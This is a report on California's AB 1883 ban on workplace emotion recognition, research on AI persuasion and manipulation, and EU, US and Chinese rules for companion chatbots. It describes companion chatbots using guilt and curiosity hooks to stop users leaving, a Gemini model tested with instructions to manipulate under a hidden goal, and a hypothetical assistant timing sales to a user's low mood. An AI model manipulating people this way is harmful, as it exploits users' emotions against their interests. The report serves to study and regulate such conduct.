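LAist, HR Dive and HR Brew's *California lawmakers look to curb use of ‘emotional AI’ at work* all treat this as a safety exception, which would let an employer collect brain data to prevent accidents. Barnes & Thornburg reads the last words as a condition on the whole sentence, so an employer may use a tool for safety or any other purpose only if neither ban covers it.

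Each side can find an argument in the sentence's history. When legislators added it in April, it included an explicit condition that the safety tool not use AI to make inferences from emotions, gait or neural data, among other things. The July amendment replaced that condition with the present wording. An employer would argue that legislators meant to lift the condition. The employer would add that the sentence is otherwise pointless, because a tool outside the bans needs no permission. The official summary of the July version described safety uses as exempt. But the August summary dropped that description, although the sentence had not changed.

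The narrower reading is probably better. The old condition listed gait and protected characteristics, which the July amendment also removed from the bans, so the new wording may just be a shorter way to refer to what remained. The Assembly's privacy committee had said the original sentence clarified that the bill did not ban surveillance technology as such. It would also be strange for the bill to set a strict necessity test for defence work but no test for safety, since an employer could defend almost any stress monitoring as a way to prevent accidents or violence.

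If courts read the ban as covering EEG headbands, a mining company that uses them will have to stop in January. It could switch to a camera that detects drooping eyelids, because the camera does not measure the nervous system and fatigue is arguably not an emotional state.

### What an employee can recover

The Labor Commissioner, who heads the state's labour standards agency, can investigate employers, issue citations and sue. Public prosecutors can also sue. They can seek a penalty of up to $500 for each violation, punitive damages, lawyers' fees, and an order to stop the monitoring.

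The penalty clause also includes employees: "An employee, the Labor Commissioner, or a public prosecutor may recover a penalty". The money can go to the employee or count as a civil penalty, but not both for the same violation. This appears to give employees a right to sue, and the California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) described the bill as creating one.

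But the clause was already in the March version, when a separate provision let workers sue. The August amendment deleted that provision, as the California Hospital Association's *AB 1883 (Bryan, D-Los Angeles)* recorded, and kept the clause. The most natural reading now is that an employee can receive a penalty the commissioner obtains for her but cannot sue under AB 1883 herself. A broader reading is harder to defend because legislators also removed a reference to section 98 of the Labor Code, under which the commissioner hears employees' own claims for money.

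She may have another route under California's Private Attorneys General Act, which lets employees sue for civil penalties on behalf of themselves, their colleagues and the state when an employer violates the Labor Code. AB 1883 is part of that code, and Senate Appropriations Committee staff mentioned the act in their analysis of the bill. Employers would surely reply that legislators deleted a right to sue from the bill and did not intend to allow suits under another law.

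The size of the penalties is just as uncertain. Suppose an employer gives 1,000 employees a weekly stress score for 50 weeks. The maximum penalty is $500 if using the tool counts as one violation, $500,000 if there is one violation per employee, and $25 million if every score is a separate violation. An early version of the bill set the penalty at $500 "per employee", but legislators removed those words in April. Illinois had the same dispute over how to count violations involving fingerprint scans.

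Enforcement of AB 1883 depends largely on officials with other priorities. The Labor Commissioner mainly enforces wage laws, and the Assembly's analysis noted that the bill is generally outside the office's usual scope. Enforcement would cost an estimated $2.5 million a year. The bill also relies on public prosecutors' general power to enforce the Labor Code, which expires at the start of 2029 unless legislators extend it, according to the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *AB 1883 (Bryan)* (2026).

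### Moods in written messages

California's ban differs most clearly from the EU's on software that reads employees' emails and chats and gives each person a mood score. The European Commission limits the EU ban to biometric data, which leaves this software out. California's text requires only that the software gather employees' communications, use AI and infer an individual's emotional state, and this software does all three.

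The amendments support this reading. The March version defined emotion recognition as the analysis of "biometric data and physical state", with facial expression, tone of voice and heart rate among the examples. Legislators deleted that definition in April, which removed the biometric limit.

An employer could argue that the law was never meant to cover text, since its supporters' main examples of emotion recognition were faces, voices and bodily signals. ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, likewise describes a ban on predicting emotions from biometric data. The employer might add that its software measures the mood of a team, not an individual. That would be a good defence if the software never scored one person's messages, but most systems would have to do so to calculate the team's average. The interpretation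 that the law covers text is untested, because the law is not yet in force and no court has interpreted it.

The ban is harder to apply when a manager pastes an employee's emails into a chatbot and asks whether she is unhappy. The mail server collected the messages and the chatbot drew the inference, so the employer could claim that neither is a surveillance tool that uses AI to infer emotions. A court might treat the two as one system, but only if it learned about the question, which the manager could ask in private.

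### The example assistant at work

From January, a Californian employer that uses the assistant's weekly stress scores will probably break the law. The law does not define "emotional state", so the employer could argue, as in the EU, that stress is a physical condition. But the assistant uses clipped messages and fast speech mainly as signs of how the worker feels. The Californian law binds only the employer, whereas the EU ban also binds the company that supplies an assistant for this purpose.

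The wristband raises a separate problem because the second ban applies to collecting neural data for any purpose. AB 1883 defines neural data almost exactly as SB 1223 does, so it is equally uncertain whether muscle signals count. If they do, an employer might break the law by requiring wristbands that only control the camera glasses.

A broad reading of the law could affect devices that help disabled employees. Cognixion makes a headset with brain sensors that lets people with the nerve disease ALS use programs such as Slack and Outlook. The law has no medical exception, so an employer that supplied the headset would have to argue that the employee is using it herself rather than having it used on her.

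Switching off the microphones and the wristband would probably not rescue the stress score, because the law's plain wording covers typed messages too.

However, the worker may never find out about the score, because AB 1883 does not require employers to disclose their tools. Bryan's failed 2025 bill would have required 30 days' written notice. If she works for a business covered by California's privacy act, she can ask for the inferences it holds about her and take the answer to the Labor Commissioner. Public employees do not have this right under the act. She might first learn of the score through a notice required by another new law, SB 947. From July 2027, it will require human corroboration and notice when an employer relies primarily on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*.

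## Experiments on persuasion and emotional influence by AI systems

California's ban protects people only at work. The need for similar protection at home depends partly on how much influence an assistant gains from information about its user's feelings. Researchers have tested chatbots that have personal facts about a user, appeal to emotion or talk to the same person for weeks. They have seldom tested a system that tracks a person's feelings and adapts its persuasion as those feelings change.

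### What personal information adds to an argument

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 600 short online debates and 900 participants in the United States. Participants argued an assigned side of a question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement on a five-point scale before and after the debate.

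When GPT-4 had the personal information, the odds that participants ended up closer to their opponent's view were 81.2% higher than in ordinary debates between humans. This means GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human opponent in 64.4% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Without the information, the odds were an estimated 21.9% higher than in debates between humans, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. The information did not measurably help human debaters.

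These results do not settle whether personalisation made the difference, although the original article concluded that it did. That conclusion requires a direct comparison between GPT-4 with and without the information, and Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026) reports a calculation error in that comparison. The corrected estimate is a 48.7% advantage for personalisation, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. With only 150 debates in each group, the data are consistent with anything from no benefit to more than doubled odds.

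A much larger set of experiments gives a more precise answer. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with language models that were trying to persuade them. In the simplest form of personalisation, the model saw the participant's initial opinion and their written reasons for it. In more elaborate versions, the team also trained models on data that included age, gender and party. Personalisation shifted opinions by an additional 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and by less than one point in every individual test. Other changes mattered more:

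| Change | Additional shift in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Giving the model information about the participant | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Choosing each reply of an open model with software trained to predict persuasion | 2.32 |
| Holding a conversation with GPT-4o instead of showing a 200-word message | 2.94 |
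| Using a March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of one from August 2024 | 3.50 |

The models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims in a conversation. Prompts that asked for deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens and exchanges personal stories, worked less well than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. However, only 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors were probably a by-product rather than a source of the persuasiveness, since telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. One month later, between 36% and 42% of the original effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

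The two studies conflict less than they appear to because they made different comparisons. Salvi and colleagues compared personalised AI with humans (81.2%), whereas Hackenburg and colleagues compared it with the same AI working without the personal information (0.43 points). Both results are consistent with a small benefit from personalisation. Choosing an argument that suited the opponent may also have mattered more in Salvi and colleagues' debates, where GPT-4 wrote only one or two sentences at each stage, than in a long conversation full of facts.

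The type of personal information used to tailor a message may also affect how persuasive it is. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), Matz and colleagues found in 2024 that messages matched to a person's psychological profile were more persuasive than generic ones. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) likewise suggests that personality traits and moral values are more useful for tailoring than demographics. But mood can change within an hour, much faster than personality, and none of these experiments shows whether knowing a user's current mood would make an assistant more persuasive.

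An assistant can be very persuasive without that knowledge. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with elite debaters who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, it was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

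The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the team limited the AI to human speed and length, its advantage over coached debaters disappeared. A voice assistant would probably lose some of this advantage because it cannot speak 300 words in an instant.

### A developer's test for manipulation

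Persuasion with facts leaves people able to judge the argument, while manipulation tries to get around their judgement, for example by frightening them or inventing a deadline. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind tested its own Gemini 3 Pro for manipulation with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some discussed it with the model, which had a hidden goal, while others read cards that argued for one side. In one version of the test, the model had instructions to use manipulative tactics. In another, it had only the goal and instructions not to deceive anyone.

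In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was instructed to use one, compared with 8.8% when it was not. In most comparisons, the model changed people's beliefs and actions about equally with and without those instructions. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change, but may not have caused it. A regulator who counted manipulative phrases in transcripts would therefore learn little about how many people had changed their minds. The count would still matter if the attempt to manipulate is itself wrong, as Akbulut and colleagues believe.

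The results also depended heavily on the topic. The model beat the cards most clearly on investments, where it made people more likely to stake a real bonus on the strategy they had chosen. It did not significantly increase the share of people who would give up part of a bonus for a trial of the supplement, the task most like the example assistant's subscription offer. Participants found the model repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, possibly because of its built-in safeguards. The tests used only text, and the team left highly personalised tactics aimed at vulnerable people for future research.

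### Emotional hooks when a user says goodbye

Many companies that run companion chatbots earn money from subscriptions and advertising, which gives them a reason to keep users talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined what six companion chatbots did when a user tried to leave. In each of 1,200 chats, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye.

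In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user in the conversation. The share ranged from 13.5% in Chai to 59% in PolyBuzz. Some replies implied that the user was abandoning the companion, and others hinted at something the user would miss by leaving. The sixth app, Flourish, focuses on well-being and used none of these tactics. The chats were very short and came from new accounts, so the figures do not show how the apps treat long-term users.

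The team then tested the tactics on 1,161 American adults, who chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. After a neutral reply, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. If the companion replied that it wanted "to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. If it pleaded that it existed only for the user, they stayed for 42 seconds.

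People stayed out of curiosity or to protest, and enjoyment did not explain the effect. In a sample of those who kept writing, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite, even when the companion had pretended to grab them by the arm. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the curiosity hook worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it did not depend on a long relationship.

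Pleading and pretended restraint carry a commercial risk for the company. In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and said how they would react. Both tactics made them more inclined to stop using the app and to warn others about it. The curiosity hook, which was the most effective tactic, had neither effect.

None of this requires a sensor or skill at reading emotion, because software can recognise the word "goodbye". But the experiments measured about an extra minute of conversation, not spending or lasting harm. They also did not test the same tactic at other points in the conversation, so they cannot show how much of its effect depends on timing.

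A companion can also prolong a conversation before the user tries to leave. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), interviewees described companions that ended every turn with another question. One man said he felt better after talking about a low mood, and his companion then pressed him to describe how he was feeling now. Such questions keep the user in the app and produce more emotional data for the company to store.

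### Attachment over weeks

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,028 British adults talked to an AI model every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user or avoid one. A relationship-seeking model joked, expressed feelings and showed personal interest. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a version of the model, with or without memory of earlier chats, and to emotional or political topics.

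On scales from 0 to 100, people who used relationship-seeking models felt 6.0 points sadder when conversations ended than people who used relationship-avoiding ones, and were 5.8 points more interested in having an AI companion in future. But they found the model less engaging as the weeks passed and felt less understood by it. About 23% of participants wanted the AI more over time while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a possible sign of dependence. The researchers would expect one additional case of this pattern for every 11 people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking model, compared with people who discussed politics with a relationship-avoiding one.

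Attachment was strongest at moderate warmth, peaking at about 0.5 on the team's scale from −1 to 1. The typical model released in 2025 scored 0.28, already fairly close to that peak, and assistants were becoming warmer each year.

Participants could clearly tell whether a model had a memory of them, but this memory had almost no effect on how much they liked the model or on their well-being. Relationship-seeking models also seemed more personalised than others when they had no memory. A warm manner can evidently make people feel known by a system that has no information about them, so the example assistant might gain its user's trust without using its record of her moods.

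Warmth also made people slightly more comfortable disclosing personal information, and emotional topics increased that comfort by 6.7 points. At work, an employee who treats the assistant as a friend will probably tell it more, and her employer could use everything she says to score her stress.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a voice strengthens such effects. In this trial by MIT and OpenAI, 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks by text, with a neutral voice or with a more expressive voice. They averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the expressive voice.

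For the same amount of daily use, people in both voice groups were less lonely than those who typed, by 0.03 to 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4, and slightly less dependent on the chatbot. These differences are tiny and hard to interpret. The voices led people to talk for longer, so comparing people with equal use partly undoes the random assignment.

The people who used ChatGPT most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the trial, even after the researchers adjusted for differences at the start. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the five minutes requested, so a bad month could have made someone both lonelier and inclined to talk to ChatGPT more.

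*Living with AI Companions* (2026) covers a longer period but has the same weakness. It surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with other humans. The researchers corrected statistically for dropouts, but they did not assign people to have a companion or go without one.

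### Evidence of benefits

People who use AI companions often say they help. Most of the young adults interviewed for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) thought their relationships with AI had been good for them. One described support through a painful break with a close friend, and those in therapy valued being able to turn to the AI between sessions. Another was unsure whether the AI had given the right answer or only the one they wanted to hear. Interviews can't show how participants would have felt without the AI, and may miss people who tried a companion and disliked it.

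In a randomised trial by Kirk and colleagues, people's mood immediately after a conversation improved by 2.5 points more on a 100-point scale with relationship-seeking models than with relationship-avoiding ones. This benefit shrank over the month, and at the end the trial found no difference in depression, anxiety, loneliness or general well-being. People who had discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics. The emotional conversations probably failed to provide a benefit rather than causing harm, since these people ended up about as well as a separate group who had talked to the AI only once.

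Loneliness fell slightly during Fang and colleagues' trial, but everyone in it used a chatbot, so the season or a holiday could have caused the change. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which AI companions relieved loneliness by making users feel heard. AI companions therefore seem to relieve loneliness in the short term, but a lasting benefit remains unproven for general-purpose chatbots. A system designed for therapy might do better, but Kirk and colleagues did not test one.

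Detecting distress early could help users more than comforting them, because an assistant that talks to someone daily might notice a decline before a doctor does. None of these trials tested that. A fair test would compare users whose assistant offers help when it detects distress with users whose assistant does not, and count how many get treatment, how soon, and how many receive false alarms. How the assistant responds to distress would matter as much as whether it detects it. De Freitas and colleagues cite research in which companion apps often responded inadequately to users in a mental health crisis, although those users had already said what was wrong.

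### Persuasion that adapts to live signals

Very few experiments have studied AI systems that adapt their persuasion to a person's bodily signals. One of them, *Sensed but Not Told* (November 2026), studies a language model that does this without the person's knowledge. According to its title, this "shapes" persuasion, which need not mean that people change their minds more. The study measures how persuasive people find the system separately from how far their attitudes move, because the two often differ. It cites charity experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language changed trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on donations.

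There appears to be no comparable experiment with facial expressions or brain signals, and none that follows the example assistant's whole path from a reading of low mood to a sale. A convincing trial would make the same paid offer to four groups:

- **No adaptation.** The assistant makes the offer at a random time in fixed words.
- **Text only.** The assistant chooses the time and wording from what the user has typed.
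- **Live signals.** The assistant also uses the user's voice, face or wristband.
- **False signals.** The assistant uses readings from somebody else, which would show whether accurate sensing matters or any adaptation works as well.

Researchers testing whether an assistant exploits sadness to sell subscriptions would have to record who paid with their own money and who still wanted the subscription a week later. They would also need to ask users how they felt when the offer arrived, because if the assistant had wrongly judged a buyer to be sad, the sale would not show that it had exploited sadness. An average could hide serious harm to a few people, so the trial should report results for distressed users separately. An ethics committee would hesitate to let researchers press these users to buy, which limits how realistic the trial can be.

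The required sample size is another obstacle. If 5% of users accept a randomly timed offer and 6% accept one timed to their mood, researchers would need about 8,000 people in each of four groups, or 32,000 in all, to detect the difference reliably. Most of them would have to wear sensors, and few universities could afford this. A company with ten million users could run the trial as a routine product test, and a one-point increase in acceptance would bring it 100,000 more subscriptions.

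## Laws on manipulative AI and companion chatbots

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned two kinds of harmful influence. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulating or deceiving anyone, and Article 5(1)(b) covers exploiting people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability, or their social or economic situation. Neither mentions biometric data, so both apply even to an assistant that reads only typed messages, which the Act's limits on emotion recognition do not cover. The Act exempts research and development but not tests of a product in real-world conditions, so a company that tested offers timed to its EU customers' moods could break the law before it found out whether the offers worked.

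### The elements of the EU ban

An authority that relies on Article 5(1)(a) must establish each element of the provision and a plausible causal link between those elements. The table shows how these requirements apply to the assistant's subscription offer on Sunday night.

| Element | What an authority must show | The Sunday offer |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Probably met, because the reason for the timing is hidden |
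| Objective or effect | The technique aims to distort behaviour materially, or does so | Probably met if the company designed the timing to raise sales |
| Impaired decision | The user is appreciably less able to make an informed decision, and makes one she would not otherwise have made | Uncertain |
| Significant harm | The decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to | Probably not met for a cheap subscription |

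The Act does not define manipulative techniques, but the European Commission's guidelines describe them as those that aim to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice, often by exploiting a psychological weakness. One of the Commission's examples, which closely resembles the Sunday offer, is an advertising system that secretly infers consumers' emotions and offers them products at higher prices when they are most likely to buy. The Commission calls this manipulation, but considers it lawful persuasion to analyse customers' emotions with their knowledge to give them better support.

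Telling users that the assistant recognises emotions may not be enough for the company to show that nothing is secret. The company could give that notice without mentioning how it times sales, and the Commission expects companies that use lawful persuasion to explain what a system is meant to achieve.

These two bans can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also points out. Suppose no one at the company wrote a rule about Sundays, but the assistant learned from past sales that this user says yes more often when her messages are short and flat. The guidelines cover manipulative behaviour that a system learns in training, but they excuse incidental behaviour if the provider took suitable precautions against significant harm. A company that trains its assistant on sales results should therefore check what the assistant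 has learned about sad customers.

The third element is harder to establish. The user knows the price and what she is buying, but not why the offer came when it did. The Commission includes a system's possible effects on her behaviour among the things she needs to know. However, much ordinary advertising relies on good timing, and under the Act's recitals, common and legitimate commercial practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

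The best evidence would come from the company's own product tests. If timing offers to users' moods raised acceptance from 5% to 6%, about five in six buyers would have subscribed anyway, and no individual buyer could show that the timing changed her decision. An authority has an easier task because it needs only sufficient indication that the technique is capable of distorting behaviour, which a comparison of timed and untimed offers could supply.

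Significant harm is the hardest element to prove. Suppose the subscription costs €12 a month and the timing brings in 100,000 extra subscribers. The company earns an extra €14.4 million a year, while each new subscriber loses €144, or less if she cancels. The Commission lists scale among the factors that make harm significant, along with severity, cumulative effects, the person's vulnerability, and how long the harm lasts. But it says the effects on individuals must be material and significant in each case, so an authority cannot simply add up small losses. The Commission also wants the bans interpreted narrowly because violations carry the Act's highest fines.

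The case would be stronger if the assistant sold something more dangerous than a subscription, such as an expensive loan, or if the subscription deepened an unhealthy attachment. The Commission gives the example of a companion app whose emotional cues make users dependent on it, encourage addiction-like behaviour and could contribute to suicide. It recognises that psychological harm can build up slowly and is hard to measure. An authority would probably need medical evidence or records from many users, and some users would already have been harmed by the time it had this evidence.

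### Vulnerable users and brain interfaces

Article 5(1)(b) omits the requirement that the user be less able to make an informed decision, because the legislators assumed that vulnerable people are already less able to resist. This would help the user of the example assistant only if the article covered her kind of vulnerability. The Commission says that it does not cover loneliness, since anyone can experience it, although exploiting loneliness may still violate Article 5(1)(a). The same presumably applies to a bad mood on Sundays.

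A long-term mental impairment counts as a disability, so Article 5(1)(b) might protect a user with chronic depression but not one who is equally miserable after a divorce. The guidelines describe a system that uses emotion recognition to support people with mental disabilities, then uses unrealistic promises about mental health to manipulate them into buying products. Temporary unemployment or heavy debt can also qualify a person for protection, as part of their economic situation. The harm must be significant in every case, though the Commission accepts that less harm may meet this requirement when the victims are children or others in the protected groups.

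Recital 29 of the Act mentions brain interfaces and virtual reality as technologies that could make manipulation easier, because they give a system more control over what a person perceives. The Commission gives the hypothetical example of a game, played through a headset that detects brain activity, that secretly trains players' brains to reveal sensitive information such as bank details. This would violate Article 5(1)(a) if it caused significant harm, but the ban does not apply to brain interfaces in general. The example assistant's wristband only reads signals. It may help the assistant better guess when to make an offer, but it gives the assistant no new way to influence the wearer.

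### Manipulation as a risk of the most advanced models

The AI Act has separate rules for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it presumes to pose "systemic risk" if their training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These developers must evaluate their models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. They can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025). Developers who sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks, one of which is harmful manipulation. The others are cyberattacks, loss of human control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

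The code covers strategic attempts to distort what people believe or do through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. Developers must assess this risk before any harm occurs, so they don't need to identify a victim or calculate a loss. Google DeepMind's manipulation tests of Gemini 3 Pro show what such an assessment can look like.

However, the code defines the risk in terms of large populations and people who make high-stakes decisions. An assistant with ten million users reaches a large population, but a regulator would more naturally think of election campaigns than of subscriptions. The duties also fall on the developer of the underlying model. If another company builds the assistant on that model and adds the rule about Sundays, the developer may never learn of it. Finally, an assessment obliges the developer to keep the overall risk acceptable, but it does not forbid a sales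 method, and one company's subscription offers would hardly affect the overall risk.

### Consumer law and the planned Digital Fairness Act

The case against the Sunday offer may be stronger under older consumer law. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans misleading and aggressive practices likely to make the average consumer buy something they otherwise would not. It does not require significant harm, so a loss of only €144 would not rule out a claim.

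The directive is also hard to apply to an assistant that uses data about one particular person, because its standard is an average consumer who is reasonably well informed and observant. When courts decide whether a practice is aggressive, they consider whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune, but only if it was grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. A bereavement would probably qualify, but feeling low for an evening probably would not.

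The European Commission reviewed EU consumer laws in 2024 and concluded that they no longer protect people adequately online, according to AKD's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The planned Digital Fairness Act is meant to close the gaps. According to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission consults on Digital Fairness Act* (2025), the topics of the public consultation include addictive design, hard-to-cancel subscriptions, and personalised advertising that exploits "personal problems, financial challenges or negative mental states".

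The last phrase describes the Sunday offer better than anything in the AI Act. A rule based on it could apply to any negative mental state, regardless of its cause or the data that revealed it. The wording would matter a lot, because if the rule covered only advertising, the company might argue that an assistant's suggestion during a conversation is part of the service.

Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for the Digital Fairness Act, promised in 2026 to propose it before the end of the year, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *EU proposal on Digital Fairness Act expected by the end of 2026* (2026). The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have to agree on a text, and companies usually get time to adapt, so binding rules are probably years away.

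### Companion chatbots in California and New York

Unlike the EU, American states regulate a type of product, the companion chatbot. New York's first law, Article 47 of its General Business Law, took effect in November 2025, and California's SB 243 followed in January 2026. New York has since added Article 48, which protects minors. The table draws on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), the New York Legislature's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026).

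| | California SB 243 | New York Article 47 | New York Article 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Chatbots capable of meeting social needs and sustaining a relationship | Systems that remember the user, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a personal dialogue | Nearly any chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive answers |
| Disclosure | Notice if a reasonable person might think the chatbot is human | Notice at the start, at most once a day, and every three hours | No suggestion that the chatbot is human or has human emotions |
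| Self-harm | A published protocol that includes referral to crisis services | A protocol to detect users' expressions of self-harm and refer them to crisis services | No content that promotes or facilitates self-harm |
| Minors | Notice that they are talking to AI, and a reminder every three hours to take a break | No special rules | Twelve categories of banned features |
| Enforcement | Injured individuals can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day | Attorney general, up to $25,000 per violation |
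| Start date | 1 January 2026 | November 2025 | 1 January 2027 |

SB 243 very likely covers the example assistant, even if its maker advertises it as a practical helper. The test is whether a chatbot is capable of meeting social needs, and one that remembers months of conversation surely is. The law exempts voice-activated speakers, but only those that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses. However, the law requires little that would affect the Sunday offer. The assistant has to handle talk of suicide properly and must not pass for a human, but it may still record the user's moods and sell to her when she is low.

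New York's Article 47 defines emotion recognition unusually broadly. It includes AI that interprets emotional signals in text, which the EU definition leaves out, as well as in voices, faces, gait and physiological data. But the law uses the term only to help define an AI companion, and a system must also meet all three conditions in the table. One condition is that the system asks the user unprompted questions about emotions. An assistant that infers moods without ever asking about them would therefore fall outside the law, although its user has more reason to worry than the user of one that asks openly.

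Neither California's nor New York's companion chatbot law would help a worker whose employer receives her stress score. California's SB 243 excludes bots used only for a business's operations or productivity, and both New York articles exclude systems for internal business purposes.

### Stricter rules for minors

Article 48, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, goes much further. Two of its twelve categories deal directly with affective data. A chatbot may not bring up a minor's emotions unprompted, in questions or other content that goes beyond a direct response. It also may not use information about a minor's health, well-being or personal matters that it acquired more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session.

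For a 16-year-old, this would rule out the note about Sundays, since the assistant can find a weekly pattern only by using what she said in earlier weeks. The rule would apply to both typed and spoken messages. Because it limits what a chatbot does with the information, a regulator can test compliance by telling a chatbot something personal on Monday and checking on Tuesday whether its answers reflect it. The attorney general can also seek the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on that data.

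The law covers minors only if the company knows their age, but before offering any of the features banned for minors, the company must use an approved method to establish that the user is not a minor. Adults will therefore also have to go through age checks if they want an assistant that remembers personal matters.

In Levy's Associated Press report *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum warned that several categories are broad or undefined. She questioned where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, if a girl tells a chatbot that she failed an exam and it asks how she feels, it might be responding directly to her or bringing up her emotions unprompted.

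California's SB 1119, which Governor Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, takes a different approach to protecting minors. It limits the time they may spend with a chatbot and requires built-in mental health resources. Operators must also alert parents if the chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). Operators can be liable if they fail to act. Levy adds that developers must assess the risks to children and submit to an independent audit.

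### China's rules on emotional interaction

China's Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services took effect on 15 July 2026. Five government bodies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued them. According to *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (Chen, 2026), the measures cover services that offer sustained emotional interaction while simulating human personality, thinking and communication.

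The definition partly resolves an ambiguity in the December 2025 draft. The draft covered AI that communicates and thinks in ways similar to humans and engages in emotional interaction, which the Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted might mean only companions or virtually all chatbots. The word "sustained" should exclude a chatbot that consoles a customer once about a lost parcel. It would be much harder to argue that the example assistant is excluded, because it has a long memory.

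China requires providers of AI companion and emotional interaction services to assess a service's safety and report to the provincial authorities before launching it, and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*). Officials named emotional dependence and information security among the risks behind the measures (Fudan University, *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy*, 2026). Providers that do not comply are liable (Duball, *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*).

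China's December draft would have required providers to assess each user's emotions and degree of dependence, and to intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction. If a user spoke of suicide, a human would have had to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Providers would also have needed separate consent to train models on a user's conversations, and users would have been able to delete their chat history. The government revised the text before issuing the final measures, so the draft shows what regulators were considering but should not be read as current law.

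### Noticing distress without exploiting it

A provider must detect a user's distress before it can respond, and the laws differ in how much detection they require. New York's Article 47 requires providers to respond when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm, which software can often recognise from a single message. SB 243 likewise requires a referral when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, and from July 2027 operators must use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". China's draft would have required providers to continuously assess every user's emotions.

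Safety is a reason to look beyond explicit mentions of suicide. Someone who writes "they'd be better off without me" may need help as urgently as someone who mentions suicide, and earlier conversations can make such a sentence easier to interpret. A company would be hard to defend if a user died after it had used records of her decline only to sell subscriptions.

The privacy argument begins with false alarms, which would outnumber correct flags even more heavily than with the workplace stress detector. Suppose 1,000 of a chatbot's million users are at serious risk in a given week, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It flags 900 people who are at risk and 9,990 who are not, so about one flag in twelve is correct. Showing all 10,890 people a crisis line number would do little harm. Contacting their families would do more, because most families would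 get a false alarm and some users would lose a secret they had good reason to keep.

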